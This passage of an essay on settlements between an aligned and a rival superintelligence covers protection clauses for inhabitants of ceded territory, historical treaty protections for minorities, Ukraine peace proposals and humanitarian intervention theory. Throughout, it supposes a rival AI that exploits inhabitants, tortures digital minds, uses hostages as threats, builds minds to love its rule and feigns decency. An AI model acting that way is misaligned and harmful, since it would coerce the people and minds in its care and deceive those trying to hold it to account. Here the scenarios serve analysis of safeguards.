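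A ban on severe suffering should therefore be a fixed constraint on what the successor may do, with the shifting weights applied only to choices within it. This may be less efficient for the two founders, but efficiency in Critch's sense counts only them and leaves out the inhabitants. The constraint needs some room for correction, since it may rest on a mistaken theory of which minds can suffer. The settlement could let new evidence change the definition of suffering while forbidding either founder to trade the ban away.

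The danger would be smaller if the founders agreed about most things. Fixed weights are efficient when the founders share the same beliefs, and two superintelligences that exchanged their evidence might reach very similar beliefs. Critch's result also assumes that both founders know the successor's policy and each other's settled opinions, which a secretive rival might not allow.

### When a predatory superintelligence restrains itself

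The rival's self-interest might provide some protection even if all these devices failed. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) models a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight but wants something humans produce, such as zinc. He argues that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the superintelligence nor leave, and it is impatient.

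If humans can move to another superintelligence's territory, the rival takes less from them, because if it took everything they would soon all leave. If they are trapped, it still has an interest in their future output. Suppose it could either seize 100 units this year and only 10 in each later year, because people with nothing left produce little, or tax them 40 units every year. Seizing everything gains it 60 units now but loses it 30 a year from then on, so it prefers the steady tax if its discount factor is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. A superintelligence that discounts by 1% a year has a discount factor of about 0.99, far above that threshold.

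Thompson's bleakest case is a superintelligence with only one chance to take anything. Humans can then produce just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. They can demand payment in advance for anything more, and a patient superintelligence will pay it.

He also warns against designing AI systems to care only about the near future, which some researchers consider safer. He argues that an impatient system has more reason to plunder, and the deterrence formula supports him. If the rival valued each year half as much as the year before, the penalty needed to deter it at the nearest star would rise to over 1,100 years' savings, even with a 90% chance of discovery.

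All this restraint, like the protection from a right to leave, depends on the superintelligence needing humans. Thompson expects it to need them because of comparative advantage. Even if the superintelligence were better at everything, it might leave mining to humans and use its own time for harder problems. But humans take up land and energy, and a rival that could build machines to use that land and energy more productively would gain by removing the humans.

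The model works even less well for digital minds. Thompson argues that a patient slave-owner would provide food, health care and education, and would avoid torture to the extent that it reduces output. But the main fear about a rival's manufactured workers is that pain might increase their output, and if it did, the same self-interest would favour inflicting it. These workers also can't threaten to work less if the rival can rewrite their motives.

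Thompson briefly considers indifferent systems. He says humans might offer one something in return for reducing the harm it does as a side effect, if the bargain is easy enough to define and enforce. This is equivalent to the protection clause, and the problem of enforcement remains unsolved.

The exit option in his model suggests that the terms should not require the aligned side to return escapees. He notes that humans lose their protection if the superintelligences collude. Agreeing to return escapees would amount to collusion with the rival and would remove whatever restraint competition provided.

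### Inhabitants as hostages

Penalties may harm the beings they are meant to protect. The United Nations embargo on Iraq began in 1990 and contributed to severe shortages among ordinary Iraqis, while Saddam Hussein stayed in power until the invasion of 2003. A rival that did not care about its inhabitants would have even less reason than Hussein had to shield them from a penalty. If looking after them took 1% of its output and a penalty took 2%, it could recover half its loss by letting them starve. That would breach the terms again, but a rival already being punished might have little more to fear.

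The rival could also deter punishment by threatening the inhabitants. In the simplest version of Thompson's model, humans punish theft only if they lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, and a superintelligence that foresees this behaves accordingly. Suppose the aligned side counts the harm from a breach as a loss of 10 units and would lose 3 by punishing it. It will punish, so the rival complies. But if the rival threatens to answer any punishment with torture that the aligned side counts as a loss of 20, punishing means losing 23 and doing nothing means losing 10. The rival can then break the clause freely, and may never have to carry out the threat.

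Moving the original inhabitants out would not remove this danger, because a rival with enough computers could create new hostages within minutes. Hostages are useful to the rival because the aligned side cares about them. If the aligned side didn't care, it could punish the rival without hesitation, but it would also have had no reason to ask for the clause.

One of the safer penalties is destroying a deposit held outside the territory, which can be done without directly harming anyone inside. Making a penalty automatic also helps, because the rival has less to gain from threats when no one can be persuaded to call it off. But if the rival miscalculated or did not believe the penalty would take effect, it would go ahead while the hostages suffered. Rescuing them by force would prevent this suffering only if the rescuers reached them before the rival could hurt or delete them.

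In a 2025 essay for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are hopeful that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so that parties could trade without trusting each other. But they doubt that a legal system able to prevent destructive threats would be both acceptable to everyone and stable. They also note that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to those who do.

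The two opinions are compatible, because a contract binds only those who choose to sign it. A party that profits from threats has a reason to stay out of any system that forbids them. The technology behind unbreakable contracts could make matters worse, since a rival that can prove it will keep a promise can probably also prove it will carry out a threat.

The aligned side could pay the rival to accept a binding ban on threats against inhabitants. Like any payment to someone who makes threats, this could encourage more threats. The aligned side could reduce that risk by seeking the ban before the rival has any hostages, and by basing the payment on what the rival would lose by complying rather than on how much harm it could do.

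## How treaty protections for people in transferred territory have worked

Human treaties provide the closest evidence on whether a rival would keep a protection clause. States have often placed people under a ruler whom others distrusted, or left them there, in return for a promise of good treatment. Under the traditional law of cession, Hernández explains, the new sovereign takes full control and may treat the territory much as it wishes. Any protection for the inhabitants therefore has to come from the treaty or from the ruler's own interests.

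### Armenians under the Treaty of Berlin

In early 1878, Russia had just defeated the Ottoman Empire, and Russian troops occupied part of the empire's Armenian provinces. The Treaty of San Stefano, signed that March, required the Ottoman government to carry out reforms there and protect Armenians from Kurds and Circassians, according to the text reproduced by Marmara University. Russian troops would still have been nearby to press for the reforms.

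Britain and other powers thought the treaty gave Russia too much, and in July they replaced it with the Treaty of Berlin. Article 61 repeated the promise almost word for word but changed the safeguard. The Ottoman government would now report its progress to the six European powers that signed, "who will superintend their application", according to the text quoted by Milwaukee Armenians, a community website. The article did not specify what the powers would do if the government made no progress, and it gave Armenians no right to complain. The congress had refused to admit the Armenian delegation because it did not represent a state.

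British consuls travelled through the provinces and reported what they saw, and in 1880 the six powers sent a joint protest. But each power had other aims in the region, and none would act alone. The sultan made no serious reforms. Massacres from 1894 to 1897 killed between 80,000 and 300,000 people, most of them Armenians. The sultan accepted a new reform programme in October 1895, during the massacres, but never implemented it. A stronger agreement in February 1914 provided for two European inspectors-general to live in the provinces. The Ottoman government abolished it that December, weeks after entering the First World War, and the genocide began the following year.

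The powers' own consuls kept them informed. The sultan had a reason to resist reform, because he had watched other Christian provinces move from reform to independence. Some historians think Article 61 left Armenians worse off than they would have been without the promise, because it made them look like agents of foreign powers that were not going to help them.

### Petitions to the League of Nations

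After the First World War, the victors tried to give minorities something closer to a legal procedure. The UN Secretariat's memorandum *The International Protection of Minorities under the League of Nations* (1947) lists seventeen states and territories that accepted obligations, from Finland to Iraq. They promised minorities citizenship, equality before the law, and the use of their own languages and schools. Most had gained land or independence from the peace treaties and had to make these promises in return. Germany was the only great power on the list, and its obligations covered only its part of Upper Silesia, an industrial region it shared with Poland.

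A complaint went through several stages:

1. A person or group sent a petition to the League's secretariat. It could not be anonymous, use violent language or ask for separation from the state.
2. The accused government had three weeks to say whether it would respond, and two months to do so.
3. A committee, usually of three members of the League's Council, considered the case in private and tried to reach a settlement with the government.
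4. If that failed, the committee could refer the case to the full Council. The accused government had a seat there for the occasion, and since the Council decided unanimously, it could block any resolution.

No committee ever heard a petitioner in person or sent anyone to investigate. Any Council member could have raised a case without a petition, but none ever did. The British statesman Arthur Balfour had pointed out in 1920 that this would be difficult, because some member would have to take on the duty of accusing another state.

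Between June 1929 and June 1939 the League of Nations received 585 petitions and accepted 338 for examination. In July 1937 Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told parliament that minorities had submitted 122 acceptable petitions from 1932 to 1936 (Hansard 1937). Sixteen reached the Council's agenda. Committees had closed 105, about two thirds of them because they found no breach. In the other 35 or so, petitioners got "some form of satisfaction", which might have been quite small.

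The procedure in Upper Silesia was better than the ordinary one, because minorities there could petition the League of Nations Council directly. By April 1931 the Council had decided 32 petitions from Upper Silesia and only eight from everywhere else under the ordinary procedure (Hansard, 1931). In 1933 Franz Bernheim, a Jewish man who had lost his job there under the new Nazi laws, petitioned the Council. Germany conceded that its anti-Jewish laws could not apply in the region, and largely suspended them there until its agreement with Poland on Upper Silesia expired in 1937 and the Jews there lost their protection. The agreement also protected Germans on the Polish side, so Germany had something to lose by breaking it.

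Opinions of the whole system vary. The United Nations memorandum concludes that minorities nowhere faced a regime of persecution and that governments respected most of their rights. It mainly credits political conditions after the war, and says that League proceedings helped but "did not play the leading part". The Swiss scholar William Rappard was much harsher. While the system was still operating, he wrote in an article excerpted in JTA's *Digest of Public Opinion on Jewish Matters* that most minorities in Eastern Europe faced treatment between gross oppression and petty unfairness. The memorandum's verdict is hard to reconcile with events in 1930, when Polish police and soldiers raided hundreds of Ukrainian villages, beat inhabitants and destroyed property. Partly because of these raids, petitions rose to 204 in the year to May 1931, but the Council found no policy of persecution.

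The states bound by minority protections resented a system that exempted Britain, France and Italy. Poland proposed several times that every League member should accept the same duties. When the others refused again in 1934, Poland announced that it would stop cooperating with international supervision until they agreed. Several governments protested, but none penalised Poland. Petitions from all countries fell from 68 in the year to May 1934 to 19 two years later, and to four in the League's last year before the war. Germany's departure from the League in 1933 also contributed to the decline. By then, probably few minorities expected the League to do much for them.

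### Hong Kong and a treaty without a court

In the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, China promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy, independent courts, and freedoms of speech, press and assembly for 50 years after the handover in 1997. The two governments registered the declaration with the United Nations as a treaty. It set up a joint group for consultation, which ended its work at the start of 2000, but it did not set up a court or arbitrator. Hong Kong's people did not sign it and had no formal way to complain under it. Britain could object, and its government has reported to Parliament on Hong Kong every six months since 1997.

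The promise mostly held for some years. In 2003 around half a million people marched against a proposed security law, and the Hong Kong government withdrew it. In June 2020, after a year of large and sometimes violent protests, China imposed a national security law without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. The authorities have since arrested hundreds of people under this and related laws, and the main opposition parties and many independent newspapers have closed. In February 2026 a court sentenced Jimmy Lai, a newspaper owner and British citizen, to 20 years in prison.

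Britain has held since March 2021 that China is in continuing breach of the Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong, but China denies this. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the declaration was a historical document with no practical meaning, and that Britain had no right to supervise Hong Kong. China also argues that the policies it promised were a statement of its own intent rather than an obligation to Britain, and that the national security law restored order. Britain's main practical response was a visa route that helped some residents leave, which did not help those who stayed.

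In 1997 China had a strong reason to comply, because Hong Kong's economy was nearly a fifth the size of China's and foreign investors trusted the city's courts. By the 2020s the figure was about 2%. Hong Kong was still a useful financial centre, but China could afford to lose some of that business, and no other state would impose a penalty large enough to change its decision.

### Åland and South Tyrol

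The Åland Islands lie between Sweden and Finland, and their people speak Swedish. When Finland became independent in 1917, most islanders wanted to join Sweden, and in 1920 Finland arrested two of their leaders for treason. Britain brought the dispute to the League of Nations, whose Council gave the islands to Finland in June 1921 on terms that Finland and Sweden then negotiated. Finland promised schooling in Swedish, limits on land purchases by outsiders and extensive self-government. The islands' parliament could send complaints to the Council through the Finnish government, and the Council could ask the international court for advice on legal points. A separate treaty kept the islands demilitarised.

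The Åland islanders did not get the country they wanted, but Finland's promise to them has lasted for over a century. The League of Nations' supervision ended when the League dissolved in 1946. Finland still extended the islands' autonomy in 1951 and again in a 1991 law, and it can't change the autonomy law without the consent of the islands' parliament. Finland had good reasons to comply. It already had a Swedish-speaking minority on the mainland and wanted Sweden's friendship, and the settlement ended a challenge to its ownership of the islands.

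South Tyrol, a mostly German-speaking province in the Alps, passed from Austria to Italy after the First World War. Italy had signed no minority treaty because it was a victorious great power. Mussolini's government banned German schools and replaced German place names. In September 1946 Italy promised Austria that German speakers would have equal rights, German schools and regional self-government. The promise became an annex to Italy's peace treaty with the Allies, but no court had automatic authority over it.

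Italy's 1946 promise of self-government for German speakers in South Tyrol worked badly for two decades. Italy gave most of the new powers to a larger region in which Italian speakers were the majority. German speakers organised a party that won nearly all their votes. In 1960 Austria took the dispute to the United Nations, which told both sides to negotiate. Separatists bombed power lines and later killed police officers and soldiers. In 1969 Italy agreed to a package of 137 measures, and a new statute in 1972 moved most powers to the province. Austria formally declared the dispute over in 1992. The province now keeps about nine tenths of the taxes it raises and shares out public jobs by language group.

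### What the two successes had in common

The treaty protections that worked seem to differ from the rest in four ways: an outside guarantor had a stake in the inhabitants' welfare, observers had access, the inhabitants could organise, and the ruler gained by complying.

| Case | Interested guarantor | Access for observers | Inhabitants able to organise | Ruler gained by complying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
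| Armenians, 1878 | Six powers with conflicting aims | Some, through consuls | Barely | No | Failed |
| League treaties, 1919 | For some minorities only | Press and diplomats, but no League inquiries | In most countries at first | Little after signing | Mostly failed |
| Hong Kong, 1984 | Britain, with little leverage | Yes, but less since 2020 | Until 2020 | Less as China grew | Held at first, then failed |
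| Åland, 1921 | Sweden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Succeeded |
| South Tyrol, 1946 | Austria, mainly from 1955 | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | Succeeded after a long dispute |

Five cases are far too few to establish this. Someone who picked two of the five at random as the likely successes would be right one time in ten. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the cases are famous and it is easy to find conditions that fit once the results are known. The conditions also tend to occur together. Finland and postwar Italy were democracies, which are usually open to observers and let people organise, so democracy alone might explain both successes.

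How well these protections seem to have worked also depends on when someone judges them. An observer would have called South Tyrol a failure in 1961 and would probably have called Hong Kong a success in 2005.

A guarantor that wants the territory for itself can make things worse. Lithuania governed the Baltic port of Memel under a 1924 agreement that gave its large German population autonomy. Although the Memel Germans were well organised and had Germany's support, Lithuania kept the territory under martial law for most of the period. In March 1939, Germany used its support for them to justify annexing the territory. Sweden's support for the Åland Islanders and Austria's for the German speakers of South Tyrol helped partly because both countries had given up trying to take the land back.

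The pattern is still useful as a checklist because each condition has a plausible mechanism behind it. The four conditions together may well not be sufficient, and an unusual case might succeed without one of them.

### What the proposals for Ukraine offer inhabitants

The same questions apply to the settlement that governments are now negotiating over Ukraine. Russia holds about a fifth of the country. Nobody has a reliable count of the people living there, though Ukrainian officials have given figures of around five or six million, including Crimea. The Bulwark's *The Moral Costs of Peace Now in Ukraine*, an essay against ceding this land, cites a United Nations commission that documented torture, rape and the deportation of children by Russian authorities. It also reports that when a Ukrainian activist asked a leading American supporter of negotiations how he weighed the harm of occupation,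 he said he didn't know exactly how to answer.

Russia also wants land it has not captured. In late 2025, Ukraine still held part of Donetsk, including the cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, which together had more than 100,000 people, according to the Greek news site Reporter.

The 28-point American plan leaked in November 2025 would have treated Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian in practice and frozen the front line in two other regions. It offered inhabitants a few protections. Russia and Ukraine would end discriminatory measures and guarantee the rights of Ukrainian and Russian media and education, and a humanitarian committee would arrange the return of detained civilians and children. A council under Donald Trump would monitor the agreement. But unlike the League of Nations' petition system, the plan gave inhabitants no one to complain to, and its general amnesty would have required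 all parties to drop complaints about the war.

Later talks focused on who would control the land. In early 2026 negotiators discussed a demilitarised zone in the Donbas, the eastern area made up of Donetsk and Luhansk. They worked on troop withdrawals and an American role in running the zone, but a Ukrainian official said in Adevărul's *Teritorii în schimbul păcii* that the idea collapsed over which flag would fly at the entrance. In November Ukraine rejected an American-backed proposal to redraw the two regions' boundaries so that Russia could claim to have conquered them completely while Ukraine kept its cities. Gândul's *Discuțiile de pace de la Abu Dhabi bat pasul pe loc* puts the land at stake at about 5,180 square kilometres.

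Talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026 produced a preliminary agreement to exchange prisoners, but no agreement on territory. On 29 November Volodymyr Zelensky offered a ceasefire along the current front line, as the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says* reports. Russia has rejected earlier offers of this kind and still demands the rest of the Donbas. The Kremlin said another round of talks was planned but had no date, according to Yeni Şafak's *Zelenskyy says Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line*.

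Zelensky also said that Ukraine would not formally recognise the annexations. A ceasefire without recognition would leave the same people under Russian rule, but Ukraine would keep its legal claim to speak for them. Such a ceasefire would not by itself bring in observers. Thomas Melia, a former American official, has warned that a ceasefire without international monitoring and penalties would give Russia time to rearm, according to Infokava's *Zelensky offers a ceasefire along the front line*.

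On the four conditions, these proposals look more like the protections that failed than those that worked. Ukraine cares about the inhabitants but is weaker than Russia. United Nations human rights monitors have no access to the occupied areas, and people who organise there in support of Ukraine risk prison. Russia could gain from complying if sanctions relief depended on how it treated inhabitants, but the 28-point plan linked relief mainly to the wider peace.

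### Which conditions a rival superintelligence could meet

A settlement between superintelligences could meet the condition of an interested guarantor better than any of the human cases did. The aligned superintelligence would care about the inhabitants and, unlike Britain over Hong Kong, would be roughly as strong as the ruler. It would also be the only guarantor, so it could not leave enforcement to five others, as each power did in 1878. But its strength might not last, and, as in Memel, the rival could have reason to see concern for the inhabitants as a prelude to conquest.

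The rival could also gain from complying if the treaty's terms rewarded it. Most states under the League's minority treaties had received their land before they had to keep their promises, so compliance brought them little more. Germany kept its promise in Upper Silesia while the agreement still protected Germans across the border. If the aligned side paid rent every year, the rival would likewise have a continuing reason to comply. That reason would weaken if the rival outgrew its need for the money, as China partly outgrew its need for Hong Kong.

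Observers could be given access to ceded territory, but their job would be much harder than in South Tyrol, where a journalist could see whether a school taught in German. An inspector in ceded territory would have to recognise suffering inside a computation.

The one condition a rival could hardly meet is that inhabitants can organise. Humans left in the territory might form parties and send petitions if the rival allowed it, but animals, minds designed never to complain, and minds that do not yet exist could not. Organised inhabitants mattered in both successful cases. South Tyrol's party kept rejecting an arrangement that Italy called sufficient, and without the party Austria would have had much less to take to the United Nations.

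Trustees could speak for minds that can't speak for themselves, but the League's experience suggests they would need a duty to look for breaches and raise every one they find. The League's Council members were free to raise any breach they noticed, but in two decades every case began with a petition from outside the Council. Under the same arrangement, a guarantor of ceded territory might never open a case about the minds least able to complain.

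## Sovereignty and intervention after a breach

Suppose the inhabitants' trustees prove that the rival is torturing minds, and the torture continues after the aligned side stops paying rent. The aligned side could then send forces into the territory. *Sovereignty and human rights*, a chapter on the ethics of war, defines a humanitarian intervention as a war to rescue people in another state from a grave crisis such as genocide or mass enslavement. The usual objection is that such a war violates sovereignty, a ruler's right to govern a territory without outside interference. The strength of this objection depends on what gives rulers that right.

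### The case for staying out

The strictest rule comes from Richard Cobden, a nineteenth-century British politician. In *Nonintervention*, he wanted international law to forbid any state from interfering by force in another's domestic affairs without its consent, even to benefit it. He sympathised with the Hungarians and Italians fighting for their freedom, and thought this rule would help them more than foreign armies would.

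Mill allows more exceptions in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), but he generally opposes a free country helping another people overthrow its own rulers. He argues that a people shows it is ready for free government by being willing to "brave labour and danger" for it, and that the struggle teaches people to put their country's interests above their own. If foreigners win their freedom for them, he thinks some general or group of conspirators will soon take it away.

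Mill's answer changes when a foreign power holds the people down or keeps their ruler in power. In 1849 the Hungarians seemed likely to win their war against Austria until Russia sent an army to help crush them. Mill thought Britain should have declared that it would help Hungary if Russia helped Austria. He considered intervention to enforce non-intervention always right, though not always prudent.

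Mill did not extend this protection to peoples he called barbarians. He thought their only right as nations was to treatment that would prepare them to become nations. Mill had spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. A superintelligence could easily classify every human society the same way.

In *The Moral Standing of States*, the American political philosopher Michael Walzer (1980) argues that a political community takes shape over generations, and that its members have a right to live under institutions they have worked out among themselves. Foreigners know too little about the community's history and loyalties to judge whether its government suits it, so they must presume a "fit" between the two, even if the government is a tyranny. The citizens may rebel whenever they like, but their right to do so does not give a foreign army the right to invade.

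His example is Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost to the Somoza government in 1978 and won in 1979. Between the two campaigns, they brought other groups into their alliance and had to make fairly explicit commitments about the regime they would set up. If a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, it would have cut this bargaining short, and the intervening state would have shaped the new regime instead.

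The presumption of fit has limits. Outsiders may help a nation in active revolt against an empire, or balance another power's intervention in a civil war. They may also intervene when a government massacres or enslaves its people, or expels them in very large numbers. Walzer thinks either the tens of thousands of murders or the millions of refugees alone would have justified India's 1971 invasion of what became Bangladesh.

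In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the philosopher John Rawls asks which societies liberal ones must tolerate. He describes Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country that does not seek to conquer its neighbours. Only Muslims can hold the highest offices, but people of other religions can practise without fear, and the rulers must consult every group and answer its objections. Rawls calls such a society "decent" and thinks others should not force it to become liberal. He calls a state that violates certain urgent rights, such as freedom from slavery and mass murder, an "outlaw state", and thinks others may intervene in grave cases.

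Rawls justifies this partly by the danger that outlaw states pose to everyone else, but that reason does not cover a cruel state that threatens nobody. Later in the book he considers such a state, an imagined Aztec-like society that is harmless to its neighbours but keeps slaves for human sacrifice. He would accept intervention if the offences were egregious and sanctions failed. A rival that tormented the inhabitants of its territory but never crossed the border would be in much the same position.

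### The reply that sovereignty depends on protecting people

David Luban, one of the critics Walzer was answering, holds that states owe a duty of non-intervention only to legitimate states. He derives a state's rights from the rights of its people, so he would treat aggression as a crime against citizens rather than against a state. In *The Romance of the Nation State*, he argues that the picture of a unified nation hides class conflict and repression. He says a tyrant's government fits the people "the way the sole of a boot fits a human face". The paper names security and subsistence as basic rights that can justify breaching sovereignty.

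In *The Liberal Case for Humanitarian Intervention*, Tesón (2001) argues that governments exist mainly to protect human rights, so sovereignty is valuable only as a means to that end. On his view, a government that commits atrocities loses its claim to be left alone. Others have a duty, and therefore a right, to rescue the victims if they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice.

Tesón tests this by imagining a federal country where one province is massacring an ethnic group. Hardly anyone would object in principle if the federal army intervened, even if this started a civil war, but many people would object if the same troops crossed an international border to stop the same crime. Tesón thinks borders can't justify this difference, because most of them result from past aggression and other historical accidents. The border of ceded territory would have a similar origin, since the two sides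 would draw it according to how well each expected to do in a war.

Tesón also quotes Kant's rule that no state may acquire another "through inheritance, exchange, purchase, or gift". For Kant, such a transfer would treat a state and its citizens as things. A rival that acquired its human inhabitants by exchange would struggle to invoke the respect owed to a free political community.

Walzer answers that someone has to decide when rights need enforcing. Rights give people authority over their own lives, and a general licence to intervene transfers that authority to foreign officials. Chandler, in *International Justice*, adds that limiting the sovereignty of weak states increases that of strong ones, which gain a right to intervene at will. This objection is hard to dismiss when only two powers exist, because any general right to enter the other's territory would in practice belong to whichever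 power was stronger at the time, which could be the rival.

### Grounds a rival could claim

*The Moral Standing of States Revisited* points out that self-determination is the central value in Walzer's account. But self-determination belongs to communities, and a rival superintelligence is not a community. At most, it could claim to be the government that a community has produced. Walzer supports the presumption that a government fits its community by noting that soldiers and police come from families and villages, so a regime that survives a long revolt must have some support. A rival with a manufactured army needs no one's support, so its survival would not be evidence of what the inhabitants want.

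A rival could also manufacture the fit by designing minds that believe in its rule, and these minds might fight hard against rescuers. For human communities, Walzer treats expected resistance as a reason not to invade, because invaders force people to risk their lives for their own community. But he values a community's beliefs because they come from its members' long shared history. Minds newly built to love their ruler have no such history, so their resistance would be a reason to fight carefully but not a reason to leave them there.

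Mill's argument supports the rival even less. He wanted people to win their own freedom because he thought they could if enough of them cared. He made an exception for foreign rule because people who love freedom may still lose to a much stronger nation. Humans, animals and most digital minds would always be in that position against a superintelligence, whether or not the rival counted as a native ruler.

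A human population left in the territory for several centuries might develop its own institutions and culture. It would then have a claim to self-determination against both the rival and the aligned side. Walzer imagines that Sweden could put a chemical in Algeria's water that would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat, with no memory of the old culture and no sense of loss. He is certain that Sweden should not use it, even though Algeria's regime is brutally repressive. An aligned superintelligence could probably change people in a similar way after a rescue. On Walzer's view, it might be justified in stopping massacres and slavery, but should leave people's religion and politics to them.

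A rival that respected its neighbours, let people leave and answered their objections would meet several of Rawls's conditions for counting as decent. He also requires officials to believe sincerely that their legal system serves justice. An indifferent rival would lack that belief, though it might be able to act as if it held it for as long as doing so served its goals.

The rival's best argument against an invasion is that it would endanger the settlement that keeps peace between the superintelligences. Luban (2018), in *R2H and the Prospects For Peace*, notes that the modern sovereign state also grew out of attempts to end a horrific war. A settlement between superintelligences would have the same purpose. Tesón also accepts that borders are useful because, like property boundaries, they let people know what to expect from each other.

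Luban, however, reports some evidence, which he calls "at best suggestive", that states that protect human rights at home are less belligerent abroad. One reason is that oppressed people rebel, and rebellions spread across borders. A rival superintelligence might be able to prevent rebellion altogether, so it could be cruel without endangering peace. In that case, the claim from peace would hold even after a serious breach. But that claim is about the danger war poses to everyone, and it gives the rival no moral right to the beings it holds. The claim's weight depends on how likely a rescue is to start a war and how much suffering the rescue would end.

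The rival might itself be sentient, and then its own interests would matter. Those interests would still not rule out intervention, just as a householder's right to a home should not stop the police from entering to free people locked in the basement.

### The responsibility to protect

Governments have tried to turn part of this argument into policy. In 2000, after outsiders had done too little in Rwanda and had acted without legal authority in Kosovo, Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty. Its 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, proposed that sovereignty should mean responsibility for a population's safety. If a state could not or would not protect its people from serious harm, the responsibility would pass to other states. The commission would have allowed military action only against large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing. It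 counted deaths from neglect, and deaths from natural disasters when the government refused help.

World leaders adopted a narrower version at the 2005 World Summit. In paragraph 138 of its final document, each state accepts responsibility for protecting its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139, the states promise to help protect populations by peaceful means. They also say they are prepared to take collective action "in a timely and decisive manner" if those means are inadequate and national authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect their populations.

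That action has to go through the UN Security Council, case by case, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The commission had discussed options for when the Council was blocked, including an appeal to the General Assembly, but the states left these out. The document is a political commitment and created no new legal right to use force.

The difference between the two versions became clear in May 2008, when Cyclone Nargis hit Myanmar and left about 138,000 people dead or missing. The military government obstructed foreign aid, and the French foreign minister suggested invoking the responsibility to protect (R2P) to deliver it by force. Other governments replied that R2P, as states had agreed to it, did not cover natural disasters. On the same reading, a rival that let people starve because it wanted their farmland might commit none of the four crimes. Animals and digital minds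 fall outside all four as courts now understand them.

A Security Council for two superintelligences would be worse than the present one if each had a veto, because the rival could block any action against itself. If neither had a veto, a third party would need the deciding vote, and both superintelligences would have to trust it with a decision that could start a war.

### Rwanda, Kosovo and Libya

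Holzgrefe's *The humanitarian intervention debate* begins with the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. On 6 April, someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, killing him. Over the next hundred days or so, Hutu extremists organised the killing of between 500,000 and 800,000 people, most of them Tutsi. The United Nations had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country. Two weeks into the genocide, after the murder of ten Belgian soldiers, the Security Council voted to cut the force to 270. In May it voted to send 5,500, but few arrived before a Tutsi-led rebel army won the war in July.

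Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the peacekeepers in Rwanda in 1994, believed that about 5,000 well-equipped troops could have prevented most of the killing. The political scientist Alan Kuperman calculated that even a large American force, sent as soon as Washington could have known that a genocide was under way, would have saved only about 125,000 of the roughly 500,000 Tutsi who died. Much of the disagreement is about timing, because the killing was fastest in the first weeks.

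Kosovo was then a province of Serbia with an Albanian majority. Fighting between Albanian rebels and government forces killed around 2,000 people in the year before NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999. Russia would have vetoed a Security Council resolution, so NATO acted without one. During the 78 days of bombing, government forces drove some 850,000 Albanians out of the province and killed thousands. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilians killed by NATO bombs.

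The expulsions had begun on a smaller scale before the bombing, and most of the refugees went home that summer, after the government withdrew its forces. Supporters conclude that NATO reversed a crime already in progress. Critics think the bombing made the crime much larger, because high-altitude aircraft could not protect anyone on the ground. An independent commission under the South African judge Richard Goldstone called the war illegal but legitimate. After the war, revenge attacks drove out well over 100,000 Serbs and Roma.

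The UN Security Council did agree to intervene in Libya. On 17 March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's army approached the rebel city of Benghazi, it authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but ruled out an occupation force. Ten members voted for the resolution, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. It was the first time the Council had authorised force to protect civilians against the wishes of a functioning government. Western and Arab aircraft stopped the advance within days, then continued to support the rebels until Gaddafi's death in October.

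Whether this saved lives is still disputed. American officials said they had prevented a massacre in a city of about 700,000 people. Kuperman argues that Gaddafi's forces had mostly attacked rebels rather than civilians, and that they would have won within weeks, with about 1,000 deaths in total. He estimates that the intervention made the war six times as long and at least seven times as deadly. In 2016 a British House of Commons committee also found that the government had overstated the threat to civilians.

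Defenders of the intervention answer that Gaddafi had promised to show no mercy, and that nobody could wait to see whether he meant it. They point to Syria, where outsiders did not stop the government's attacks on a similar uprising and hundreds of thousands died. The comparison is weak because Syria differs from Libya in many ways, but Kuperman's figure also depends on a guess about what a vengeful army would have done in a captured city. There is better evidence that the mission changed from protecting civilians to overthrowing the government, and that Libya fell into further civil wars.

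Russia and China said the coalition had abused the resolution, and repeatedly vetoed draft resolutions on Syria. The Council has not since authorised force against a functioning government to protect its people. In 2025, twenty years after the summit, governments still endorsed the principle in General Assembly debates, but it did not protect the people of El Fasher, a city in Sudan. In June 2024 the Council had demanded that the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, end their siege of the city. The group ignored the demand, and no outside force came to protect the city. In October 2025 the group captured it and killed thousands of people. In February 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported that the attack bore the hallmarks of genocide.

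Governments failed to act at El Fasher mainly because they were unwilling to take on the burden of a rescue. Lack of information played little part, since satellite images had shown the group building an earth wall around the city for months. Few governments claimed that sovereignty protected the group's actions. An aligned superintelligence might care more than those governments did, but it would also face a far stronger opponent.

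### Intervening for animals

Cochrane and Cooke (2016), in *Humane Intervention*, ask whether the liberal case for humanitarian intervention extends to animals. They adapt a theory by the philosopher Simon Caney and defend each of its premises. The first is that intervention can sometimes work. The second is that sentient animals have interests strong enough to give them at least a right not to suffer at others' hands and a right to go on living. The remaining premises are that these rights oblige outsiders to help as well as to refrain from harm, and that no state has a right to rule if it ignores them.

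There is therefore just cause to intervene in every state on Earth. The United States alone kills over nine billion land animals for food each year. Yet Cochrane and Cooke conclude that no military intervention for animals could be justified at present. No international body has authority to protect animals, and every state that might intervene is committing the same wrong on a massive scale, so its intervention would be hypocritical.

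They also weigh human lives more heavily, because most humans have long-term plans and a stronger psychological connection to their future selves. An invasion that risked many human deaths to save chickens would usually be disproportionate. They can imagine exceptions, such as stopping the annual dolphin hunt at Taiji in Japan, or closing a vast slaughter operation at the risk of only a few human lives. This restriction might matter less in ceded territory, because the rival's machines would do the fighting and some of them might not be sentient.

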